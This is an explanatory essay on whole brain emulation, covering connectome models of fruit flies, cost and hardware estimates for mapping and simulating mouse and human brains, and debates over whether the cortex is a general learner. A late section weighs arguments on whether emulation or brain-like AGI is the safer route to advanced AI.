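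Lappalainen and colleagues also found that wiring predicts neurons' activity better when connections are sparse. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, to stand in for unknown brains, and trained a copy of each with the same connections but without giving it the connection strengths. When the networks had only 10% of all possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a typical correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. At 80% of possible connections, it was 0.38. Giving the copy rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. These results are encouraging for copying brains, because brains have sparse connections and synapse counts give a rough idea of their strength. But these were small networks in which signals run only forwards, while brains have many loops.

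### Flies with bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats.

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains which parts came from data. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, whose wiring comes from the connectome. The visual system is by Lappalainen and colleagues, but its signals hardly affect what the fly does, and Eon calls them somewhat "decorative". The body is a published simulation with 87 joints. Earlier researchers trained the walking controllers to imitate real flies, and Eon modified them slightly. To connect the brain to the body, the team hand-picked a few neurons whose activity would set forward speed, turning, grooming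 and feeding, and decided how strongly each would act.

Eon compares this arrangement to a car, whose path an observer can predict from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means that the connectome only supplies the control signals, while a trained system produces the walking. Grooming and feeding depend more on the wiring, because the brain model produced the right signals for both before it had a body. Eon concedes that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour. Shiu also told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it is not "a full blown copy of a fly".

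Eon's fly was limited in part by its connectome, which stopped at the neck. The neurons that drive the legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses.

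Within days, people were posting videos in which the male fly's connectome seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, run Doom, work in Minecraft or steer a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and concluded that most of the demonstrations with available code do not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber player had trained it heavily on a single track, and it fails on others and makes little use of what is on the screen. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which put a very flexible trained network on top of the connectome or ran the training through the connectome itself.

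In November 2026, Mason McGill, who also worked on the visual model, presented a more careful model at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), the team linked each of 96 leg muscles in a digital fly to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that of living flies. Stimulating those neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn.

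Here the anatomy determines which neurons move which muscles, a link that Eon's fly mostly lacks. The model also uses machine learning, but the source does not specify what the team trained or on what task. Until they publish the model, outsiders cannot tell how much of the walking comes from the wiring.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a preprint about what they called a "digital sphinx". They took the worm's connectome, assumed values for the missing properties of its neurons, kept all of it fixed, and connected it to a simulated fly. Signals from the fly's body went into the worm's neurons, and an ordinary artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. They trained this translating network by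 reinforcement learning, with higher scores for movements more like those of real walking flies. The simulated fly learned to walk realistically.

The sphinx uses a worm's wiring to drive a simulated fly's body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain a plan for moving six of them. A simulated animal can therefore move like the real one without having a realistic brain. If the stage between brain and body has enough adjustable weights, training can produce the movement with almost any brain.

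The sphinx result does not show that a fly's wiring is irrelevant to walking, nor does it undermine the two 2024 studies. Shiu and colleagues' model had no trained output stage, and Lappalainen and colleagues checked that their predictions got worse when they removed details of the wiring. The result is also only an indirect reply to Eon. The company had released no paper or code, so Brunton and Tuthill's team had to choose their own task and training method, and the sphinx's behaviour depends more on its trained stage than the behaviour of Eon's model does on its hand-chosen links.

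The journal eLife published the preprint with comments from three reviewers, who liked the warning but wanted better evidence for it. The team asserted that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's connectome, but had not tried one. One reviewer asked them to run the experiment with a random network, a shuffled connectome, or some other simple system in place of the worm. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory similarly told The Transmitter that anyone who builds a simulated fly this way should check whether a random connectome can do the same.

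Two reviewers objected that the worm's wiring may have contributed something. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, and walking is rhythmic too, so the worm's network might have supplied a real rhythm that the trained stage turned into steps. If so, the same approach might not work for a task such as finding the way by sight. A random network would help to test this explanation, because it would have no evolved rhythm.

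One of them also asked how the team would have recognised that the model was meaningless if they had not known from the start that the brain was wrong. Most builders put a fly's connectome in a fly's body and hope the result means something, so they don't start with a brain they know is wrong.

### Shuffling the fly's own wiring

For flies, Muñoz Arias ran the kind of control the reviewers wanted. The experiment modelled the male connectome and a similar map from a female as networks of about 160,000 integrate-and-fire neurons each, and put them in simulated bodies for walking and flight. Muñoz Arias took the links from motor neurons to muscles from published anatomy instead of using a trained translator, and compared the real networks with shuffled ones. Some shuffles swapped a neuron's partners for others of the same cell type. Others kept every connection but shuffled the number of synapses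 in each.

Three abilities came from the wiring. Sugar on the mouthparts extended the proboscis, the legs resisted when something pushed a joint, and the circuits for single legs produced a rhythm. The shuffles affected them differently:

| Measure | Real wiring | Partners swapped within cell type | Synapse counts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MN9 pulses per second in response to sugar, male | 51.0 | 50.6 to 54.4 | 0 to 4 |
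| The same, female | 20.1 | 24 to 45 | 0 |
| Movement of a pushed joint, as a fraction of its movement with the muscles off, male | 0.29 to 0.51 | 0.60 to 1.01 | 0.60 to 1.01 |
| Legs with a rhythm, out of six, both flies | 4.75 | 0 to 2.75 | 0.25 at most |

Feeding depends on which types of cell connect and how strongly, but not on which individual cells connect. The resistance of the legs depends on the individual cells as well. The leg rhythm mostly survived swaps between neurons of the same type if each neuron stayed with its own leg, so it also seems to depend largely on cell types.

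The wiring alone did not keep the fly stable. On the ground, the fly stepped with one or two legs at a time and tipped over. In the air, it tilted past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for walking and stable flight, including a trained one for flight. The connectome could only steer these controllers, much as in Eon's fly.

Muñoz Arias also showed that a shuffling test can mislead. A team led by Minnick had reported that the female fly's connectome could steer a simulated fly to food by smell, and that shuffled versions could not. Muñoz Arias rebuilt their simulation, and the fly reached an average of 22.8 of 32 food sources, against 6.2 with shuffled wiring. This difference looks like strong evidence that the wiring contains a navigation circuit.

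But the steering came from a rule Minnick's team had written by hand, which slows the legs on the side where the smell is stronger. The network supplied only one number, the attractiveness of the smell, which the rule multiplied its effect by. Shuffling the wiring had reduced this number from 1.50 to 0.15. When Muñoz Arias fixed it at 1, the shuffled network reached 22.9 sources and the intact one 23.5. With the rule switched off, the intact network did no better than random wandering. The rebuilt fly did not match the original's score of 30.25, so the two simulations may differ in other ways. Still, the test shows that shuffling can make a network look responsible for behaviour that a person programmed.

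Muñoz Arias's own results also depend on choices. The leg rhythm appeared only after a switch from neurons that fire pulses to neurons with a smoothly varying firing rate. The legs resisted a push only because Muñoz Arias guessed that the joint sensors can fire up to 200 times a second; at 100 there was no reflex. The paper lists about 150 numbered assumptions of this kind. Two of the behaviours it tested show that the approach can still fail. Sugar under the feet never triggered feeding in either network, though it does in real flies. A looming dark disc triggered a take-off signal in the male's network but never in the female's. Gaps in the female map may explain some of that difference, but one animal of each sex is too few to tell.

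### Why a fly may be an easier case

Mineault points out that wiring varies little from fly to fly and accounts for much of what a fly does, whereas learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex. The successful models rely on this. Lappalainen and colleagues reduced a million unknowns to 734 by assuming that all cells of a type behave alike, and the feeding circuit still worked when Muñoz Arias swapped cells within a type. In an animal that learns most of what it does, two neurons of the same type may differ because of the animal's experience. A model that gave them the same constants would leave out some of what the animal had learned.

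Inborn behaviour also makes the predictions easier to check. Shiu and colleagues built their model from one dead fly and tested it on living ones. This works because nearly every hungry fly reaches for sugar. To test predictions about a learned habit, they would have needed the fly they had mapped.

These models leave out learning, although flies do learn. Shiu's and Muñoz Arias's networks have no rule for changing their connections, and the training in Lappalainen's model represents evolution and development more than anything a particular fly learned. The fly models are therefore encouraging evidence that a brain's inborn circuits can be copied, but much weaker evidence that a person can be. To copy what a person has learned, a modeller would probably need to recover the strengths of individual synapses, whereas averages were enough for the fly's feeding circuit.

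## The mouse and the human brain: what copying them would take

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fruit fly, and a person has about 86 billion. Nobody has a complete wiring map of either brain. Computers can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but researchers lack the measurements that would make such a network behave like a mouse or a person. One model predicts how a mouse's visual neurons respond to new videos, but its builders trained it on recordings and did not use the wiring.

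### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) is the fullest early case for copying a human brain. They argue that builders would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. A computer that kept applying those rules would, they argue, behave as the brain does, whether or not anyone understood why. For example, if a rhythm shared by many neurons helps the brain tie an object's colour to its shape, a correct simulation of the neurons would produce that rhythm even if its builders had never heard of it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders would need some theory to decide which data matter and to test the result.

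Copying a brain is different from imitating a person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it was missing, because it would contain whatever the brain had stored.

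The argument depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Engineers can predict what a computer program will do without tracking the electrons in the chip, because the small-scale physics hardly affects the logic. In turbulent water, however, small eddies change large ones, so a simulation that leaves out the small ones goes wrong. Emulation requires the brain, like the computer, to have a level below which finer details can be left out, and nobody knows whether it does. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence an animal's decision, so small disturbances do not always die out. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

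They list eleven levels of detail at which someone might try to copy a brain. This table shows when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power to run a copy of a human brain in real time. The years are based on two trends, a faster one for supercomputers and a slower one for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Faster trend | Slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
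| 1 | Modules that process information, as in classic AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
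| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The fly model with one fitted constant is at level 4. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants thought a human emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two hoped a lower level would do, and two thought parts of the emulation might need level 8 or 9, at least at first.

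A project with $1 billion could start about 11 years earlier on the faster trend and 19 years earlier on the slower one, which puts level 5 between 2022 and 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. If level 6 is necessary, the same calculation gives 2033 to 2068.

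These dates are for hardware only. Sandberg and Bostrom knew that somebody would also have to work out how neurons behave from how they look, but they thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for scanning. They also saw no obstacle to trying to copy an invertebrate's nervous system straight away. Work on the roundworm has since shown that missing measurements can stop a project that needs hardly any computing power.

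### Two projects that set out to build a brain

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss university, in 2005. In July 2009 he told a TED audience in Oxford that a simulation of the human brain was coming: "We can do it within 10 years." *10 years ago, the Human Brain Project promised to simulate a human brain* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2019) noted that the deadline had passed without such a simulation.

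By then Markram had also founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 as one of two flagship research programmes. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) describes what followed. In 2014 the leadership cut much of the research on cognition, and more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. The next year, the board replaced the three-person executive committee, which included Markram. The project had expected €1 billion but received €607 million.

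The Human Brain Project produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions, a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, and EBRAINS, a shared platform for brain data and simulations. It also supported a 356-patient trial testing whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. But it did not simulate a human brain. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Nature, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

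Whether this counts as failure depends on which promise the project is judged by. Its goal in 2012, as quoted in its brochure *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, was to lay "the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research, and it arguably did. But Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won the money without a ridiculously ambitious goal.

Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* says the mission is complete because the team had developed all the main algorithms for building "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain". One of these algorithms places neurons in each region according to known densities and distributions. A digital brain built this way could have the right number of cells in the right places, but its builders would still have to show that it behaves like a real one.

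### Recording, mapping and simulating since 2008

Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into recording a living brain's activity, mapping its structure after death, and simulating the result.

Recording brain activity is the furthest behind. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, twice a second, with the head held still. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) assumes that detecting individual pulses across the whole mouse brain would take 200 measurements a second from each of its 70 million neurons, or 14 billion a second. That is 7,000 times the 2 million a second that the largest recordings collect. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future, because physics limits how much can be measured in a living brain. That limit does not apply to dead tissue, which researchers can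 spend years slicing and imaging.

Simulating a brain takes a lot of memory. A mouse brain simulated with simple neurons needs 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes in total. One of the best AI chips (GPUs) could do the arithmetic but holds only 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take four to seven of them. For a human brain, Schons estimates 1 to 3 petabytes and about 20,000 GPUs, which would still spend most of their time moving data. That many GPUs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The faster trend in the 2008 roadmap, which had $1 million buying enough processing power for level 4 by 2019, was therefore much too fast.

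Even so, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes overall that experimental data are the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the largest simulation, with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. It ran on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But for lack of data, its connections were mostly educated guesses. According to Schons, the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

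### The price of a wiring map

Mapping has made the most progress. The 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and a person may need 40 hours or more to correct the computer's tracing of one. Schons puts the cost of this proofreading at about $1,000 per neuron.

At $1,000 and 40 hours of work per neuron, 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion and take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million people working full time for a year. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* considers a map of the whole mouse brain feasible at a budget of $1 billion, which would require the full cost per neuron to fall to about $14.

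That now looks possible. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If it saved that much on every mouse neuron, proofreading would cost $12.50 per neuron, or $875 million in total. Imaging would add $200–300 million, according to a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Schons sees a path to a mouse map in about five years for $100 million. It relies on PATHFINDER, on swelling the tissue so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and on giving each neuron its own mix of coloured proteins so that it is easier to trace.

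Mapping a human brain would cost far more. At $12.50 per neuron, proofreading alone would cost more than $1 trillion. The summary budgets $100 billion for a human map, or about $1.16 per neuron, and its chart shows the cost falling to about $1 per neuron by 2030. But the cost took almost four decades to fall from $16,500 to $100 per neuron, a factor of 165, and it would have to fall by another factor of 100 in a few years to match the chart.

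These sums pay for a wiring map but not for recordings of activity. Schons guesses that a working emulation would cost about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s, if someone first succeeds with an animal that has under a million neurons. The mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons also expects the first human map alone to cost about $100 billion, more than the whole human emulation, and so seems to assume that mapping will get cheaper again.

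Even in the optimistic version, Schons expects builders to combine data from many individuals, which would produce a generic human brain without any one person's memories. Eth's definition of whole brain emulation requires the emulation to be of a particular person, and Eth places generic brains somewhere between emulation and brain-like AGI.

### What the mouse models predict

The best-studied piece of mammalian brain is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse was awake, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes. They then sliced and imaged the same tissue, which contained about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Programs found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Modellers need both recordings and wiring from the same animal to learn how structure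 determines activity, but such datasets are very rare.

The MICrONS model that predicts activity, however, starts from recordings of neural activity rather than from structure. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Tolias and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on recordings from several mice watching natural videos. After a little more training on data from a new mouse, the network could predict that mouse's neural responses to new videos. It also predicted responses well for kinds of images missing from its training, such as noise patterns and dots drifting together.

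Wang and colleagues' model successfully predicts how neurons respond to unseen stimuli, but emulation needs a way to work out activity from structure. They did the reverse, using their model of the activity to predict features of the anatomy, including which neurons connect. The model also takes the mouse's running speed and pupil size as inputs, so it does not predict behaviour.

The largest detailed simulation of mouse cortex starts from biology instead. In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese collaborators announced that they had simulated almost the whole cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the partners. It divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the voltage in each, which places the model at roughly level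 5. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

GeekWire reports that the builders used two Allen Institute databases, one of cell types and one of connectivity. No neuron-by-neuron map of the whole mouse cortex exists, so the simulation's individual connections cannot all be copied from a real mouse. The Allen Institute's video, in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, shows the simulated cortex in a resting state. Simulating this state tests whether the computer can run the model, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute calls the result "a technical milestone". The simulation does not predict what a mouse will do, or how its neurons will respond to something it sees.

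### Would emulation arrive in time to matter?

Emulation in the late 2040s would come well after most current forecasts for AGI built by machine learning. Schons doubts that AI will speed up emulation by much, because the slow steps involve tissue, chemistry and hands-on skills that take years to learn. Even a team helped by AGI would have to test its methods on mice, then prepare, slice and image a human brain, so emulation would probably follow AGI by a year or more. Anyone who wants emulation to come first would therefore have to give AGI developers a reason to wait.

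The reason people give is safety. As Eth recounts, Nick Bostrom ranked brain-like AGI as the most dangerous of the three routes in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that it would be messier than AGI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with human values, and that it would also lack the compassion a copied person might have. Of the other two routes, he leaned towards designing AGI from scratch, because he expected such systems to outperform copied brains eventually. Humanity would therefore have to go through that dangerous transition anyway, and emulating brains first would add a second one.

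Eth ranks emulation first because it could make the later transition safer. Copied people could work on making that transition safe faster than biological humans could. Small errors in a copy might do little harm, since brains tolerate small disturbances. Psychologists also already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. Because the brain is messy, a copy would find it hard to improve itself quickly. In Eth's ranking, safety follows a J-shaped curve. It falls as designs become more like the human brain, then rises steeply once they are close enough to carry over human values.

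Some of these advantages look weaker now. Eth cites an estimate that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than people, but the Fudan simulation ran 120 times slower than a brain, with simpler neurons and too few synapses. Renting Schons's 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. If emulation arrives after AGI, the copies can't help design the first AGI. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but is now less sure because AI is developing so fast.

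### Whether partial success would do harm

A project aiming for the safe end of the J-curve has to pass through the dangerous middle, and may stop there. Some critics conclude that emulation research does more harm than good, though they accept that a complete emulation could be very valuable. Some parts of the brain will be easier to copy than others, so researchers will find out how certain parts compute or learn long before they can copy a whole person. AI companies are better placed than neuroscientists to turn those partial results into products. The research would then speed up AGI without delivering the human values that were supposed to make it safe.

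These critics also expect researchers to use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. Training can more easily find parts that work than parts that work the way human ones do, so the result would be more capable without being more human. Models of the fly's visual system give some support for this. Trained models with the fly's own wiring detected motion almost as well when one of their cell types preferred the opposite direction from the real cells.

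Defenders can answer that some emulation research reveals little of use to AI companies. A wiring map doesn't contain the learning rule, which is probably what they would most want. The fly's feeding model shows that a map can predict some behaviour without a learning rule. A project could therefore copy the wiring and the fast electrical signals but leave out learning. The critics reply that such a copy could not form lasting memories and might behave like the person for only a minute or so, which would make it about as useful as a language model. They seem right about the finished copy, but their reply doesn't show that the mapping done to build it is harmful.

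Eth also saw the danger, and proposed choosing which technologies to develop based on which route they would help most. For example, the tiny probes that emulation probably needs would help it more than they would help brain-like AGI. They would also help brain-like AGI compete with AGI designed from scratch, but Eth expected the two brain-based routes to mature at about the same time, so a small push was more likely to change which of those two came first. This was reasonable in 2017, when Eth could treat all three routes as serious contenders. If machine learning reaches AGI decades before anyone can copy a brain, helping emulation overtake brain-like AGI will matter much less, and so will any emulation methods that other AI developers could reuse.

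## The cortex as a general learner, and AGI built on its principles

Builders of brain-like AGI would need to know how the brain learns, but they wouldn't need a map of anyone's synapses. How hard it is to learn this depends mostly on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which plays a large part in seeing, moving, speaking and planning. If the cortex uses one general method everywhere, builders could work out that method once and leave the rest to training, but if it is a collection of special-purpose parts, they would have to work out each one.

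### One learner or many evolved parts

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) compares two accounts of the brain. The first, evolved modularity, comes from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They describe the mind as a set of programs that each evolved to solve one problem, such as recognising faces, choosing a mate or watching for predators. In their view, learning mostly supplies data to these existing programs. Cannell defends the opposite account, the universal learner, in which a newborn has the machinery for learning, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits, and has to learn every significant mental skill.

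If the brain is a set of evolved parts, engineers building AGI would have to design or rediscover a long list of mechanisms, and the result might think very differently from a person. Cannell, who sees the brain as a universal learner, expects AGI to come from designs much like the brain's, perhaps suddenly, once someone can train a network of about the brain's size. The same learner would become a visual system if trained on pictures, and something like a human mind if it grew up in a humanlike body. We could infer from its architecture that it can learn almost anything, but we could predict very little about what it will do.

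Cannell's main theoretical argument is that the genome is too small to specify every connection in a large brain. It could do so for a brain of 1,000 neurons, but the first visual area of the human cortex alone has about 200 million, and larger brains develop from about the same amount of genetic information. The genome must therefore describe how to build a module and repeat it. This limits how much detail the cortex can have at birth, but it doesn't rule out innate skills. Fairly short instructions can build a working circuit if it doesn't matter which individual cells connect, as in the fruit fly's feeding circuit.

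### Rerouted senses

In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported that they had operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the relay station that normally passes signals from the ear to the auditory cortex. As the animals grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex began to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

A companion experiment tested whether ferrets could see with this cortex. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and left the other normal. They trained the ferrets to go to one waterspout after a light and another after a sound, showing the lights only to the normal side. When they later showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets usually went to the spout for lights, so they treated these signals as sight without having been taught to. They saw less sharply than with a normal visual cortex, which Cannell suggests may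 be because the surgery was crude.

The human evidence comes from blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011 Thaler and colleagues scanned two of them and found that they processed the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision. Cannell thinks this is especially strong evidence because echolocation requires fast coordination between making clicks and hearing echoes. People are unlikely to have an evolved program for it, so the brain must be able to assemble the skill from parts that normally do other things.

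Cannell overstates the case by calling this evidence "decisive" against evolved modularity in the cortex. The ferret experiments show that one sensory area can take over much of another's function, but not that either area could learn language or planning.

A commenter on Cannell's essay gave several reasons to doubt that the cortex is a general learner. Rerouted areas work less well than the usual ones. Each skill is found in much the same place in different people, and even in different species. Damage to one area can cause a specific and lasting disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born. The commenter suggested that the brain may have a general learner only as an inefficient backup for when its specialised parts fail.

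Cannell reasonably suggests that each area of the cortex may take up its usual job because of where its inputs arrive, so the area closest to the signals from the eyes becomes visual. The effects of damage are weak evidence about whether a skill was learned or innate, since damage would destroy either kind. But if the cortex were fully general, people should recover more completely than they often do. Cannell replies that people do recover after strokes, but that this takes time because another area has to learn the skill.

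The best reply to the point about newborns is that parts of the brain other than the cortex control newborns' behaviour. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026). He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. He also warns that experiments on infants are easy to misread. For example, two respected books report that newborns imitate an adult sticking out their tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

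This defence makes the theory harder to test. If a newborn does something clever, a supporter can attribute it to the brainstem or to learning in the womb. The theory would fail if someone found a useful behaviour that the cortex controls and the animal never had to learn, but it is difficult to trace a newborn's behaviour to one part of the brain.

### The layers of the cortex

Most of the cortex has a similar layered structure, which led the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle to suggest that all of it works in much the same way. Byrnes agrees, with caveats. Most areas have three to six layers, but the thickness of the layers, the shapes of the neurons and the long-range connections all vary, and one study distinguished 180 areas. Byrnes compares these differences to running one learning algorithm with different settings. He points out that three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer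 cortex, which would be surprising if they ran unrelated algorithms, because two such algorithms would be unlikely to have useful versions at every step between them.

If the whole cortex runs similar algorithms, learning is the obvious explanation for why one area handles vision and another handles language. Engineers already train transformers to produce text, images, music or the movements of a robot. But the similar appearance of cortical areas doesn't prove that they run similar algorithms, since the AND and OR units also look identical until someone measures their weights.

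Recent atlases of the brain's cells offer some independent support. Neuron types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than in the cortex and cerebellum, which contain most of the brain's neurons. This is what we'd expect if the large regions repeat a few standard modules and most special-purpose circuits are elsewhere.

### Networks that resemble cortex before training

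Cannell also points out that many learning algorithms, trained on the right sensory data, develop features like those in the cortex. He takes this as proof that one learning algorithm could explain the cortex. But because so many algorithms produce these features, we can't tell from the resemblance which one the brain uses, and some of the resemblance may not come from learning at all.

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University tested this in 2025. They built dozens of networks of three kinds: transformers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. They gave them random weights and measured how well their responses to pictures predicted recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and people. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that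 some of the convolutional networks came close to classic trained models at this. These networks reduced the picture's spatial detail from layer to layer while increasing the number of filters. The same changes did little for the other two kinds of network.

Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* that structure alone can help explain why networks resemble brains. In *AI*, a news report on the study, Adrien goes further and suggests that the initial design could matter more than lengthy training.

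That goes beyond the evidence, because researchers still had to fit a second set of weights to predict the recordings from a network's activity. A very wide random network has so many features that some will happen to be useful, and the fitting picks those out. Luck can't explain why convolutional networks did better than the others, so the architecture does contribute something. But an untrained network that resembles the visual cortex in this sense still can't name the object in a picture until someone trains at least its last layer.

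Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, used an automated search to find architectures that match the brain. With random weights, the selected networks matched it better than trained image classifiers did. The search chose architectures by how well they matched brain data, so this selection partly substituted for training. The architectures that best matched later stages of visual processing also became competitive at classifying images once trained.

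Training still adds a lot to a model's resemblance to the brain. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) separately varied the architecture, training and type of images in one family of vision transformers, and compared the models with human brain scans. Larger models, more training and images closer to what people normally see all increased the resemblance. The models came to resemble the first sensory areas early in training, but needed much more training to resemble areas further from the senses.

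### A learning part and a steering part

The most detailed account of brain-like AGI is Byrnes's series of 15 posts, first published in 2022 and revised as recently as June 2026. Byrnes counts an AGI as brain-like if it is intelligent for the same underlying reasons as people, whether its builders copied the brain's methods or reinvented them. He does not want anyone to build such a system soon, and compares himself to people who work on earthquake safety, who prepare for earthquakes without favouring them.

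Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions. It learns from scratch, meaning that its signals help the animal no more often than chance until it has learned something. The genome supplies this part's architecture, which includes the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning, and the rest comes from experience.

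The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch. It runs reflexes and sends rewards to the learning part. A squirrel's steering part might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status, so similar learning methods would produce very different animals. The steering part can also lead an animal to learn behaviour we would call instinctive. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to recognise a good song but not to sing one. Its learning part could try out sounds until the steering part rewarded them.

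This division would explain why the brain processes sights and sounds twice, once in each part. For example, a mouse runs away from an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird of prey. The mouse's cortex may learn to recognise that shape, but the neurons that will represent it aren't fixed in advance, so the genome can't connect them to an escape reflex. The brainstem therefore needs its own detector, with fixed wiring.

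Byrnes finds another clue in the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They mix incoming signals in many combinations, which seem to be partly random. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it could hardly specify all those connections. If the combinations are random, the neurons that receive them have to learn which ones are useful.

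Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's account a "remarkable synthesis". The article's author had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific targets for training different parts of the cortex. Byrnes's account conflicts with the views of evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, and of researchers who think evolution gives the cortex useful skills before birth, much as engineers start from an already trained network. Byrnes is confident mainly because he has used his theory for years to explain facts about the brain and keeps finding satisfying explanations. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

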